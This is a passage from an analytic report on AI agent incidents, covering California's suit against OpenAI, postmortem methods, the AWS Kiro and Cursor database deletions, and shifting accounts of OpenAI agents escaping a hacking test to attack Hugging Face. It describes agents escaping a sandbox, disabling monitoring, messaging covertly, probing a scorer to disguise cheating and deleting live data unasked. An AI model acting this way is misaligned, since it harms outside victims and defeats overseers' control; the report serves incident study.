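Legal pressure on OpenAI began within two weeks of its announcement. On 3 August, Iowa announced that it was leading 15 states in demanding answers from the company (Iowa Attorney General, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). The states told OpenAI to preserve its records and halt certain high-risk tests (Fox Business, *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*). Their letter (Iowa Attorney General, 2026) cites press coverage, including an embarrassing leak to Reuters, whose sources said OpenAI had not noticed the attack for a week.

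Alabama followed with a subpoena later in August. *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (Insurance Journal, 2026) reported that the state's attorney general was investigating whether OpenAI's "inability or unwillingness" to make its products safe had broken consumer protection law. OpenAI promised to give the authorities a technical report and to publish its findings, and it published a report on 26 August. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* reported that California opened its own investigation in September and served a subpoena at the end of the month, by which time OpenAI was disclosing further incidents.

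California sued OpenAI on 16 November. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that the company misled the public about its safeguards and that its testing is a public nuisance. The state is asking the court to order changes, take away profits from the practices and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation against each defendant. If each of the roughly 80 losses of control described below counted as one violation by each of the two named OpenAI entities, the penalties would total only about $400,000. They would be far higher if every user who was misled counted as a violation. OpenAI could hardly have estimated C reliably when it was deciding what to publish.

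Bonta uses OpenAI's own publications against it, and they are the kind that safety researchers need. Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. He also cites a research report, published a month later, which found that more capable models are harder to supervise.

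The state also relies on OpenAI's private disclosure to the authorities that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Radar Digital's *California sues OpenAI over safety failures in AI agent tests* (2026), the attorney general's office says that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. Radar Digital is a small outlet, so the figure needs confirmation. If it is right, OpenAI had made public at most about a third of the incidents it had recorded, even after months of official pressure. Not all the incidents were necessarily attacks on outsiders, and some may have been too minor for most companies to announce.

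California says OpenAI refused to provide detailed information about the full set and answered subpoenas mostly with public material, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. These are allegations in a lawsuit, and no court has ruled on them. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general. In a statement quoted in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), it adds that it published a technical report, commissioned and published an independent one, and notified the affected organisations.

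### Does liability deter candour or punish negligence?

OpenAI complains that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. Another developer might conclude that publishing less is safer. If a company's research on its own monitoring failures is used as evidence against it, lawyers will want to review such research before it is published, and perhaps before it begins.

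Another reading is that California is suing over negligence and deception, which disclosure only helped prove. The state alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, and missed signs of escape in the weeks before the attack. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of failing to implement the continuous monitoring its own safety framework called for. Hugging Face had detected the attack without OpenAI's help, so silence would not have concealed it. If OpenAI faced no liability, its victims would bear the losses from its mistakes and it would have less reason to prevent them.

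OpenAI's behaviour so far partly supports both readings. It kept publishing after the August letter and subpoena, including the material that California later used, so the threat of liability did not silence it. But it mostly published accounts of selected incidents, and California says it resisted giving a complete list. A company worried about lawsuits might well do this, since a full list could reveal events that nobody else knows about, but so would a company that simply disliked scrutiny.

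Under the decision rule, larger damages for an incident discourage disclosure, while larger penalties for concealing it encourage disclosure. In the earlier example, the company disclosed when q was above 50%. If larger damages raise C from 10 to 30, that threshold rises to 78%. If C stays at 10 and a larger concealment penalty raises P from 6 to 30, the threshold falls to 20%. California's suit could raise both C and P, because it challenges the testing as well as OpenAI's alleged deception and lack of transparency.

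However, the rule leaves out prevention. Higher damages may make companies disclose a smaller share of their incidents, and may also motivate them to prevent incidents. Either effect would lower the public count.

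## How outage postmortems assign blame to agents, users and settings

A company that discloses an incident usually names a cause, often from several it could have named. Software engineers have an established method for finding causes, called the postmortem. Most postmortems stay inside the company and the public gets a short statement, but the method is still useful for judging that statement.

### How engineers write a postmortem

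Google's *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter on how the company runs reliable services, advises teams to decide in advance which events require a postmortem. Common triggers include any data loss and any monitoring failure that left people to discover the problem themselves.

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing division, calls its postmortems Corrections of Error. According to AWS's *Why you should develop a correction of error (COE)*, the writers build a timeline, using data wherever possible. The timeline starts with the first trigger, such as a faulty change, even if the team only noticed the problem later. The writers must explain any gap of more than 10 to 15 minutes. They then ask how the team detected, diagnosed and fixed the problem, and what allowed it to happen. The main product is a list of remedies, each with a priority, a responsible person and a due date.

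Google and AWS both want this process to be blameless. For Google, that means finding the contributing causes "without indicting any individual or team" and assuming that everyone meant well and acted sensibly on the information they had. The reason is that engineers who expect punishment will hide problems, and AWS notes that the person who knows most about an incident often has the most at stake.

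A blameless postmortem still records what people did. If an engineer typed a destructive command, the writers ask why the command looked right at the time and why the system accepted it.

The convention of assuming that people acted sensibly on the information they had suits AI agents less well. An agent has no job to lose, so investigators don't have that reason to go easy on it. Safety researchers also want to find out whether the agent acted sensibly, and an investigator who followed the convention would be assuming that it did.

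### Where to stop asking why

AWS recommends finding causes with the "five whys", a method in which investigators ask why about each answer in turn. In its example, a problem occurred because someone took an action, and the action went wrong because of a typo. Nothing checked for typos because the process didn't include such a check, and the process didn't include one because the program used for typing commands didn't offer it. An investigator who stops at the second answer blames a careless person, while one who continues to the fifth blames a missing feature, even though the facts are the same.

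AWS tells writers to keep asking why until they are confident that they have the complete chain of events, but they could always go further and ask why the company chose a particular program or why nobody had time to replace it. Google has senior engineers check whether the root cause is "sufficiently deep", which is also a matter of judgement. A single chain can also be misleading, because several conditions often have to coincide to cause an incident. AWS's *Using 5 Whys analysis in incident reports* describes a tool that lets investigators follow several branches.

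*Why I don't like "Correction of Error"* (2025), a post by the reliability specialist Lorin Hochstein on the blog Surfing Complexity, argues that a defect alone cannot cause an outage, because software that is running normally contains many undetected defects. Hochstein also argues that calling a working practice an error explains little if it has succeeded almost every time, and that a new rule against it may drive staff to riskier workarounds.

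Hochstein's objection suggests that "the root cause" is usually one necessary condition among several. A writer may pick it because it is easy to fix or the least embarrassing. There is still a point in looking for causes, since removing any one of the necessary conditions would have prevented that particular outage.

### The December 2025 AWS interruption

In mid-December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, failed in one of AWS's two regions in mainland China. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that an AI agent had been involved. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the report, which relied on four people familiar with the matter. They said engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make certain changes. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption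 lasted 13 hours.

The newspaper also reported that AWS treated its AI tools as extensions of the engineers using them and gave the tools the same permissions as the engineers. The engineers had not needed a second person's approval, which AWS would normally require. A senior employee said there had been at least two outages of this kind and called them "small but entirely foreseeable".

Amazon replied with a public correction around 20 February, according to Quinn (2026) in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*. Amazon wrote that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said that someone had misconfigured a role (a set of permissions), and that the same problem could have arisen with any developer tool or manual action. The company stressed that the interruption had affected one service in one of its 39 regions and that no customer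 had enquired about it.

Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* quotes Amazon as calling the involvement of AI tools a "coincidence" and saying that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". Amazon also said that Kiro requests authorisation by default before it acts.

The two accounts agree on more than the word "correction" suggests. Amazon did not deny that Kiro made the change, and by calling AI's involvement a coincidence, it conceded that AI was involved. It described the interruption as "brief" but gave no alternative to the 13-hour figure. Amazon did call the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson then told GeekWire that this event had happened elsewhere in Amazon, so the disagreement was about which part of the company it had affected.

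The two sides differ mainly over the cause. Applying the five whys to the public evidence shows how each could reach its preferred label.

| Question | Answer | Label for an inquiry that stops here |
|---|---|---|
| Why did Cost Explorer fail? | Kiro deleted the environment, according to the Financial Times's sources | AI error |
| Why was Kiro able to do that? | It had the engineer's permissions, which were too broad | User error |
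| Why did nobody stop it? | The change did not need a second person's approval | Missing review |
| Why did it not need approval? | Amazon has not explained this publicly | Company policy |

Even "user error" is ambiguous, because Amazon has not said who configured the role. If an administrator misconfigured it, the Amazon engineer who ran Kiro may have had no part in the error that Amazon blames.

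Amazon's guidance tells investigators who find human error to ask why that error was possible. AWS's *REL12-BP02 Perform post-incident analysis* lists identifying only human error, without providing training or automation to prevent it, as bad practice. Amazon avoided this by adding safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to live systems. But its public label still gives human error as the cause, which its engineers are supposed to investigate further.

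### Could any tool have caused the same fault?

Amazon's argument about other tools is correct as far as permissions go, since a script or a tired engineer with the same role could have deleted the same environment. This shows that the role was dangerous, but not that the agent made no difference.

Kiro apparently selected the deletion itself, whereas an ordinary script deletes an environment only if somebody has written that instruction into it. *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (Hochstein, 2026) argues that agents can pursue a goal in ways that human colleagues would not expect, but its main example is the OpenAI attack on Hugging Face, which has little bearing on a failed spending dashboard. A person might have made the same choice as Kiro, since engineers also delete and rebuild environments when they believe that nothing important depends on them.

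Amazon also said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. Testing a claim about frequency requires the number of changes made as well as the number of outages. Suppose, with invented numbers, that engineers working by hand cause one outage in every 50,000 changes to live systems, and that agents have made 10,000 changes. If agents were equally reliable, they would cause 0.2 outages on average, and the chance of two or more would be just under 2%. Two outages would be a strong sign that agents were less reliable. If agents had made 500,000 changes, the expected number would be ten, and two outages would suggest that agents were more reliable.

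Amazon could presumably count the changes made by agents and by engineers, but it has not published a comparison of the two. A fair comparison would also have to match the tasks, because engineers may give agents easier work than they keep for themselves.

### Three counterfactual questions

Much of the dispute goes away once "what caused the outage?" is divided into three counterfactual questions, each asking what would have happened if one condition had been different.

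Without the agent, the outage would have happened only if the engineer, working by hand with the same broad permissions and no review, had also deleted the environment. The insiders' account suggests the engineer would not have done so, but nobody has published evidence about what engineers usually did in that situation.

Without the broad permissions, the outage almost certainly would not have happened in the same way, because the system would have refused the command. This is the strongest part of Amazon's argument, though it is unclear whether Kiro would have tried another route.

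Deleting a live environment is a conspicuous step, so a careful second reviewer would probably have objected, though a hurried one might have approved it, especially if the plan did not make clear that the environment was live. Amazon's decision to make peer review mandatory suggests that it expects reviewers to catch some of these mistakes.

On the insiders' account, the outage happened only because Kiro chose deletion, its permissions allowed it and nobody was there to stop it. Removing any one of these conditions would have prevented the whole outage, so the blame cannot be split into shares that add up to 100%. The insiders can be right that Kiro's choice was necessary even if Amazon is right that the permissions were too. But it does not follow that the cause was "not AI", as Amazon claimed. A headline that blames only the AI is also wrong, because it leaves out the other conditions.

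| Condition to test | Records that would settle the question |
|---|---|
| The agent | Kiro's full transcript, including the engineer's request and any approvals; the commands it ran; records of how engineers had fixed similar problems; repeated runs of the agent from the same starting point |
| The broad permissions | The role's settings that day and the history of who changed them; access logs; a test of the same command under the intended role |
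| The missing review | The approval rules in force and any exemption for AI tools; the plan that a reviewer would have seen; how often reviewers reject comparable changes |

The Decoder reports that Amazon wrote an internal postmortem of the outage, and it might contain many of these records. AWS customers who want to avoid a similar accident can already learn from the public account to restrict an agent's permissions. Researchers studying how agents choose their actions mostly need the records about the agent, almost none of which are public.

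### A reference that disappeared

Amazon had a similar dispute in March 2026, after several outages on its retail site. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages* cites reports that Amazon lost about 120,000 orders in an outage on 2 March and 6.3 million in another on 5 March. Amazon staff prepared a document for a meeting about the outages, and it listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents dating back to the third quarter of 2025. Somebody deleted the reference before the meeting, according to the Financial Times, which saw both versions. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes the Financial Times reporting, and *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) notes that CNBC also reported the deletion.

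Amazon published another correction around 11 March. It said that only one of the recent incidents had involved AI tools and none had involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon nevertheless called the cause "unrelated to AI" and blamed its systems for letting a user error have too broad an impact.

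The deletion may have been a routine correction, since reviewers are supposed to remove mistakes from drafts, though it looks suspicious. The draft described a trend over several months, while Amazon's correction was about outages within a single week, so they could both be accurate. Roytburg also cites CNBC's report that Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president responsible for the site's infrastructure, had told staff that safeguards for generative AI were not yet fully established. That makes it more likely that the concern in the draft was genuine, but it does not show how many outages AI contributed to. The document's edit history and the postmortems of the individual incidents would help show whether the editor deleted the statement because it was wrong or because it was embarrassing.

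The claim that the outage was "unrelated to AI" is harder to defend. The bad advice was a cause unless the engineer would have made the same mistake without it. The engineer might have done so after reading the same outdated wiki, but Amazon did not argue this. The outage was still not an agent incident as defined here, because a person took the harmful action.

### The Cursor deletion, as the customer told it

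In April 2026, a customer was the first to describe an agent's failure. Jeremy Crane, the founder of the car rental software start-up PocketOS, wrote on X that the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had deleted his company's live database and backups in nine seconds. He said the agent did this with a single request to Railway, which hosted both.

Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a separate copy for testing. When it ran into a problem with its credentials, it tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. The resulting outage lasted 30 hours. Crane spent a day helping customers reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

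Railway soon confirmed most of the sequence. Abdelwahab reproduced the command in a post on Railway's blog, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent had found an access token, a kind of stored password, on the user's computer. The token gave access to the customer's entire account, and Railway admitted that its set-up process "didn't make it obvious" which level of access to choose. People who deleted a storage volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but deletions through the API, the interface for programs, took effect immediately. Railway recovered the data and extended the 48-hour delay to the API.

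The same counterfactual questions apply. The agent deleted something nobody had asked it to delete, the token gave it access to the live data, and the deletion required no confirmation and took effect without delay. Railway said its system had treated the request like one from any script, a point similar to Amazon's. But Railway still considered the agent relevant, arguing that an agent's interpretation of a task can drift and that an agent may not recognise which data a business depends on, and it also changed its product.

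Railway may have been candid largely because the two companies each held part of the evidence. PocketOS had its exchanges with the agent and Railway had a record of the request, so each could have contradicted a false account from the other. In the AWS case, a single company owned the agent, the permissions and the logs. Railway's explanation was also good for its business, since the post then promoted Railway's tools as safer ways for agents to work.

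When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it generated text saying it had guessed that the deletion would affect only the staging environment. This is plausible, but like the Replit agent's text about panic, it was generated after the event in answer to a question. The text also quoted a rule against destructive "git commands", which manage versions of code. Taken literally, that rule did not cover storage volumes. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) left out this limit and reported that the agent had ignored a safeguard against destructive actions. For a researcher, breaking an explicit rule is a different kind of failure from not extending it to a similar case.

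The customer's early account also contained an error that spread. Crane wrote that the backups were gone, but Railway later said it kept separate disaster backups and that the deletion had made the customer's ordinary backups look unavailable. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in its incident monitor, repeats the error, describing "all backups" as deleted.

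### The moral crumple zone

Many people who read Crane's post blamed Crane for trusting an agent with important work. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, calls this tendency to blame the nearest human the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's analogy, a human operator absorbs the blame for a failure and protects the technology and its makers, even though the operator had little control over the system.

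One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, so the pilots had to fly by hand at high altitude. They made serious mistakes, but they had rarely practised this kind of flying because the automation normally did it.

Amazon's "user error" explanation partly fits this pattern. The engineer may not have configured the role, and Engadget reports that Amazon's leadership had set a goal of 80% weekly use of Kiro and was tracking adoption closely. Amazon also sells Kiro, so blaming the user protects its product. But the engineers reportedly chose to let the agent work without intervention, and Amazon named no one publicly and changed its procedures. The label may have protected Kiro's reputation more than it harmed any engineer's.

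Sometimes the user accepts the blame. Nolan describes how engineer Alexey Grigorev was using Anthropic's Claude Code to update a website when the agent destroyed the site's live database. A set-up mistake on a new laptop had caused the automation to misidentify which systems were real. Grigorev recovered the data with help from AWS and wrote that he had "over‑relied on the AI agent" by letting it make and carry out changes without the usual checks.

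Grigorev had more control than the operators in Elish's account, because Claude Code can be set to ask permission before it acts, so some of his self-criticism seems fair. A reasonable test is whether the person had the information, time and authority to prevent the failure. Someone who must approve hundreds of an agent's commands a day has the authority to prevent a failure but may not have the time. Even when the user deserves some blame, investigators still need to ask why the agent did not check what it was about to delete.

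### The November 2026 outages

People can also blame an AI agent without evidence that one acted. Starting on 12 November 2026, a run of outages in the United States disrupted Microsoft email, Apple's iCloud and JPMorgan Chase's banking services. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) halted flights nationwide, and a network at the National Security Agency (NSA) went down. Walker (2026) reported in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* that people online immediately suspected an "AI agent doomsday". Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin suggested that AI systems that can write and change code could be contributing. A Fortune headline described bank accounts and airline tickets as "under attack from rogue AI".

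The organisations involved gave more ordinary explanations. Chase blamed an internal software bug, and the FAA said a flood of network traffic had destabilised old equipment. Microsoft cited a months-old bug, increased traffic and reduced server capacity.

Hurried patches, which are software updates that repair security flaws, soon emerged as another explanation for some of the outages. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a Washington Sun report in which three people familiar with private talks in Congress said that bank executives and the NSA had blamed such patches. AI models had found the flaws, and organisations were rushing to fix them before attackers with similar tools could exploit them. Microsoft's monthly update in October fixed about 1,400 flaws, compared with about 170 a year earlier. In *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026),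 a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team also linked botched patches to the banking outages and the one at the NSA.

If this explanation is right, AI was an indirect cause of those outages, because without it engineers would have known of fewer flaws and had fewer patches to install. Nobody has reported that an agent broke these systems or installed the patches on its own. Restricting agents' permissions would therefore have done little to prevent the outages, but more testing before installation might have helped.

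The patch explanation also needs better evidence than anonymous accounts of private meetings. It is convenient for a bank, which can present an outage as a result of protecting its customers. It also may not apply to the whole week. Liz Fong-Jones, a technical fellow at the software company Honeycomb, told Walker that the incidents had very little in common and that cascading failures have happened for decades. It is doubtful that there was even a wave of outages. The website Downdetector received nearly 6 million US problem reports in the week to 16 November, the most in a year, but it counted only three major outages over the previous 30 days, compared with a typical five.

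Forlini points out that it is still unclear what information the AI tools gave the people who approved the patches. A tool may have exaggerated the danger of a flaw, or recommended so many changes at once that nobody could check them properly. If its warnings were accurate and manageable, the testing was more at fault. A bank could help settle this by publishing the tool's original warning with the test results for the patch that failed.

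## How accounts of the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident changed

The intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best-documented agent incident so far. Hugging Face, OpenAI and an outside team have all published accounts of it, so readers can check the first disclosures against later evidence. OpenAI's agents were taking a hacking test when they escaped the test environment and reached the internet. They broke into Hugging Face's servers, copied private data and source code, and lost their access on 13 July.

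Hugging Face published the first account, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), on 16 July. OpenAI (2026) named its own models as the attackers in a post on 21 July, and extended the post on 28 and 29 July. On 26 August, OpenAI released a technical report and a shorter summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The same day, the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research released the results of an outside inquiry, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

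Press reports disagree about when Hugging Face published its postmortem. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) and noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* both gave 27 July. A later article, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), gave 29 July. That is too late, because *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Willison, 2026) linked to the postmortem on 28 July. Hugging Face edited the postmortem on 29 July, which may explain the later date.

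| Date | Account | Main new information |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face's first disclosure | An autonomous agent had broken in; nobody knew which model it ran on |
| 21 July | OpenAI's first disclosure | The models were OpenAI's and were taking a test called ExploitGym |
| 27 July | Hugging Face's postmortem | A reconstruction of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July |
| 28 July | OpenAI's update | The agents had also used accounts on four other services |
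| 5 August | OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference | Agents had been exchanging messages without permission since May |
| 26 August | OpenAI's technical report and summary | Staff had seen warning signs before the attack |
| 26 August | METR and Redwood's report | About 700 agents had joined the attack, mostly to learn how the test was scored |

### Who noticed the attack

Hugging Face wrote on 16 July that its AI-assisted monitoring had flagged the intrusion, and the later accounts agree. It added that it had improved its alerts so that a serious signal would reach someone within minutes on "any day of the week". Much of the attack took place over a weekend, so the old alerts may have been slower, but Hugging Face did not say in the post how long detection had taken.

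OpenAI's post of 21 July described the break-in and then said, "OpenAI's security team discovered this anomalous activity internally." In context, this suggests that OpenAI had caught its agents attacking Hugging Face, although just after that the post credited Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the activity on its servers.

OpenAI's technical report describes a less flattering sequence. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was at risk. On 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI. By then the agents were attacking OpenAI's own systems, which had no part in the Hugging Face break-in. On 20 July, investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' stored files and warned Hugging Face, which replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials while responding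 to its own incident.

OpenAI's July sentence is therefore accurate only if it refers to what the agents were doing inside OpenAI on 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended. OpenAI told the public within about a day of connecting the two events. In July, before OpenAI confirmed this order of events, Forlini relayed a Reuters report that the company had realised its role only after Hugging Face's announcement.

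METR's report also raises the possibility that something on OpenAI's side limited the attack before Hugging Face ended it. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at once. By early that day, all eleven agents that METR had identified as the attack's main coordinators had stopped. METR thinks an outside process probably ended the runs but could not find out why. Activity had already fallen sharply when Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

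### Warnings before the attack

In its first post, OpenAI described the test environment as "highly isolated" and mentioned no earlier trouble with it. The August documents revealed at least three warnings.

In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and some internet access that OpenAI had not allowed. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the internal network. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and found that its agents were using a message board, but the on-call staff advised that "stopping the evaluation run was not required". On 4 July heavy agent activity caused an outage, and the investigation the next day found that agents had gained administrator-level control of the affected system. OpenAI took that system offline, closed the weaknesses it had found and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, but agents had regained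 internet access by the next day.

The technical report does not explain the advice of 27 June. The staff may have thought that agents probing a network during a hacking test were doing roughly what the test required. OpenAI now promises clearer rules about who can stop a run, so the staff may also have been unsure about that.

The report also says that the message board's existence was not apparent in early July to the leaders responsible for incident response, even though responders had identified one on 27 June. Both statements can be true if the finding never reached those leaders. Some people at OpenAI therefore knew important facts that its July posts left out, but there is no evidence that the people who wrote those posts knew them or that anyone chose to withhold them.

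Even in August, the alert was easy to miss because the sixteen-event timeline in OpenAI's summary lists no events between 26 June and 4 July.

The warnings change the explanation of the incident. Readers of the July post could conclude that unexpectedly capable models had broken out of a well-isolated test, and that the remedy was better isolation. The August documents show that agents had got out before and that people had noticed, so part of the remedy is to make sure warnings reach someone who can stop the run.

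OpenAI also says that its current system for monitoring agents' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This claim is weaker evidence than the record of the alerts, because OpenAI tested the monitors on an incident it had already studied and had used what it learned to improve them. An earlier alert would have achieved little if staff had again let the run continue.

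### Other services and OpenAI's own network

OpenAI's first post named only one outside victim, Hugging Face. A week later OpenAI reported that the agents had also used accounts on four other services during the incident, and a few more accounts during other evaluations. The agents had used one of the four services to relay traffic and another to store data. OpenAI said they had only read from the remaining two.

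At about the same time, Modal, a company that rents out computing power, said that an OpenAI agent had accessed its systems. Forlini reported that Hugging Face then "quietly" changed its postmortem to make clear that the agents had entered an unsecured application belonging to one of Modal's customers and that Modal's infrastructure was intact. The correction was accurate, but a researcher who had saved the first version would have had no obvious reason to check for a revision.

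OpenAI's technical report confirmed the point about Modal. It referred to the service that the agents used for storage only as "Organization 1". METR looked for other organisations that the agents had broken into on their way to Hugging Face, and a quick reading of the results showed no major ones apart from OpenAI itself. The terms of METR's review excluded victims unconnected with the Hugging Face attack, so METR could not check OpenAI's statement that nothing else was as severe.

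OpenAI's agents also did more damage to OpenAI than its July posts revealed. The first post said that the agents had moved through the research environment to reach the internet. The technical report adds that on 19 July, nearly a week after the attack on Hugging Face ended, agents gained administrator control of a research cluster.

### Which models took part

In its first disclosure, Hugging Face wrote that it did not know which model the attacker's agents used. It said they might have run on a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or on an openly available one. Neither possibility was quite right, because the agents ran on OpenAI models that the company was testing with reduced safeguards.

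In its first post, OpenAI attributed the incident to a combination of models, "including GPT‑5.6 Sol and an even more capable pre-release model". OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told Fortune that the company had mentioned only two of the models involved. A week later, OpenAI said that the "pre-release" model was a research prototype it had never meant to release. In August, it said that two models had taken part and that the prototype was responsible for most of the activity. METR attributed about 95% of the attacking agents to the prototype and 5% to Sol, though it could not exclude a small contribution from other models.

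The small share matters because the public can use Sol, although the tested version lacked some of the public version's protections. According to OpenAI's report, one Sol agent repeated the break-in on another Hugging Face server, and a second agent copied part of a private dataset into a public one.

OpenAI also said on 28 July that no model planned for upcoming release had taken part in exploiting Hugging Face. That still appears to be true, but it does not cover what happened on 19 July, when agents running another internal model used material left behind by earlier agents to regain administrator access to one of OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI did not intend to release that model either, but it came from the same family as Astra, the company's next model.

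The reported number of attackers also changed. Hugging Face's postmortem, as quoted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, described "an autonomous AI agent". METR found that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages and about 700 joined the attack. Hugging Face had reconstructed what the attacker did, but only OpenAI had the transcripts showing that hundreds of separate agents were cooperating. This is a reason to compare a victim's account with the developer's, even when the victim is careful and has little to hide.

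### What the agents wanted

OpenAI wrote in July that the agents had broken in "to obtain test solutions". METR and Redwood concluded that the agents had done so mainly to learn about the scorer, the program that grades the test.

The order of events is the best evidence for the scorer explanation. Within hours of setting up their main message board on 8 July, the agents worked out how to generate the correct answers. They held back because they believed the scorer would also check whether they had found the answers by the intended method. The attack on Hugging Face came days later, when the agents already had the answers and so had little reason to steal them. In a statement to Forlini, the investigators said that the agents spent nearly all their effort on making it look to the scorer as though they had earned their answers. In fact, OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so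 the agents could have passed without attacking anyone.

METR's data on individual agents are less decisive. An AI model labelled the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. It tagged 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or records of other attempts, so at least 86 had both tags. When limited to one main motive per agent, it labelled about 60% with the scorer and about 30% with solutions or records. METR warns that these two motives were often hard to tell apart and that it had no time to inspect the labels in detail.

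The sample also leaves out agents that joined earlier, such as the one that found the first working credentials. The agent that first ran its own commands on Hugging Face's servers wrote that it might find other agents' hidden logs for its exact task. Such logs could have helped it solve the task or understand the scorer.

By August, OpenAI's explanation combined the two motives. Its summary still calls looking up solutions online "a primary driver" of the incident, but also says that, in many cases, beliefs about the scorer led agents to keep attacking Hugging Face days after they had found the right answer. OpenAI and METR now differ mainly in emphasis, and the order of events supports METR's.

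The difference matters for safety research. Stealing answers is ordinary cheating, and keeping the answers out of reach would help prevent it. Studying the scorer to disguise cheating is closer to evading oversight, and to prevent it a developer would need a scorer that is hard to fool and a way for agents to report that a task is impossible. METR found only rare and weak signs that the agents wanted to deceive people rather than automated checks.

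All these explanations rely heavily on the agents' written reasoning. Anthropic withdrew a similar judgement about its own incidents after replaying the events with altered evidence. METR could not run such a test because OpenAI had cut off access to the prototype after the incident, even for its own researchers. The restriction was a sensible precaution, but it left no way to find out whether the agents would still have attacked if, for example, they had known that the scorer checked only the answer.

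### Corrections, late additions and a dispute

| Claim | Early account | Later account | Type of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker's model | Unknown (Hugging Face, 16 July) | OpenAI's models (21 July) | Ordinary correction |
| The unreleased model | "Pre-release" (OpenAI, 21 July) | A prototype never meant for release (28 July) | Ordinary correction |
| Modal's infrastructure | Status unclear (Hugging Face, 27 July) | Intact (29 July) | Ordinary correction |
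| Other services | None named (OpenAI, 21 July) | Four accounts on four services (28 July) | Late addition |
| How OpenAI found out | "Internally" (OpenAI, 21 July) | Through a separate alert, then contact with Hugging Face (August) | Late addition |
| Cooperation between agents | Absent from OpenAI's July posts | About 700 agents in the attack (METR, 26 August) | Late addition |
| Earlier warnings | Absent from OpenAI's July posts | Late May, 27 June and early July (OpenAI, 26 August) | Late addition |
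| Motive | Test solutions (OpenAI, 21 July) | Mainly the scorer (METR, 26 August) | Disputed interpretation |

Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, argues that "the public account changed because the evidence changed". This fits Hugging Face well, because in its first post the company separated what it had confirmed from what it was still assessing, including whether the attack had affected customers' data. The explanation also fits much of what OpenAI added, since nobody could have reconstructed the work of hundreds of agents in two days. But it does not fully explain why warnings were missing from OpenAI's first post, because OpenAI already had that evidence, though its investigators may not have found it yet.

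On 22 July, OpenAI's post was reliable evidence that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, but poor evidence of why OpenAI's controls had failed. OpenAI called its findings preliminary, but also wrote that "all evidence suggests" the agents were fixed on finding a solution. Hugging Face said plainly that it did not know which model had attacked it, and did not have to retract that statement.

*AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) quoted critics who saw the gaps at the time, including Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who directs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Toner wanted "far more details" so that people could learn from the incident. OpenAI's August report answered many of the open questions, but Forlini noted that it still left out the prompt OpenAI's researchers had given the agents. METR partly filled that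 gap by reporting that the researchers had told the agents to use only the intended flaw in the target software and warned them that any other approach would fail.

### The terms of the outside inquiry

The METR and Redwood inquiry was not independent by this report's definition, which requires that the company neither control nor edit the investigators' work, although METR and Redwood call it independent. OpenAI set the dates, agreed on the questions with the investigators, supplied the data and could remove any non-public information from their report.

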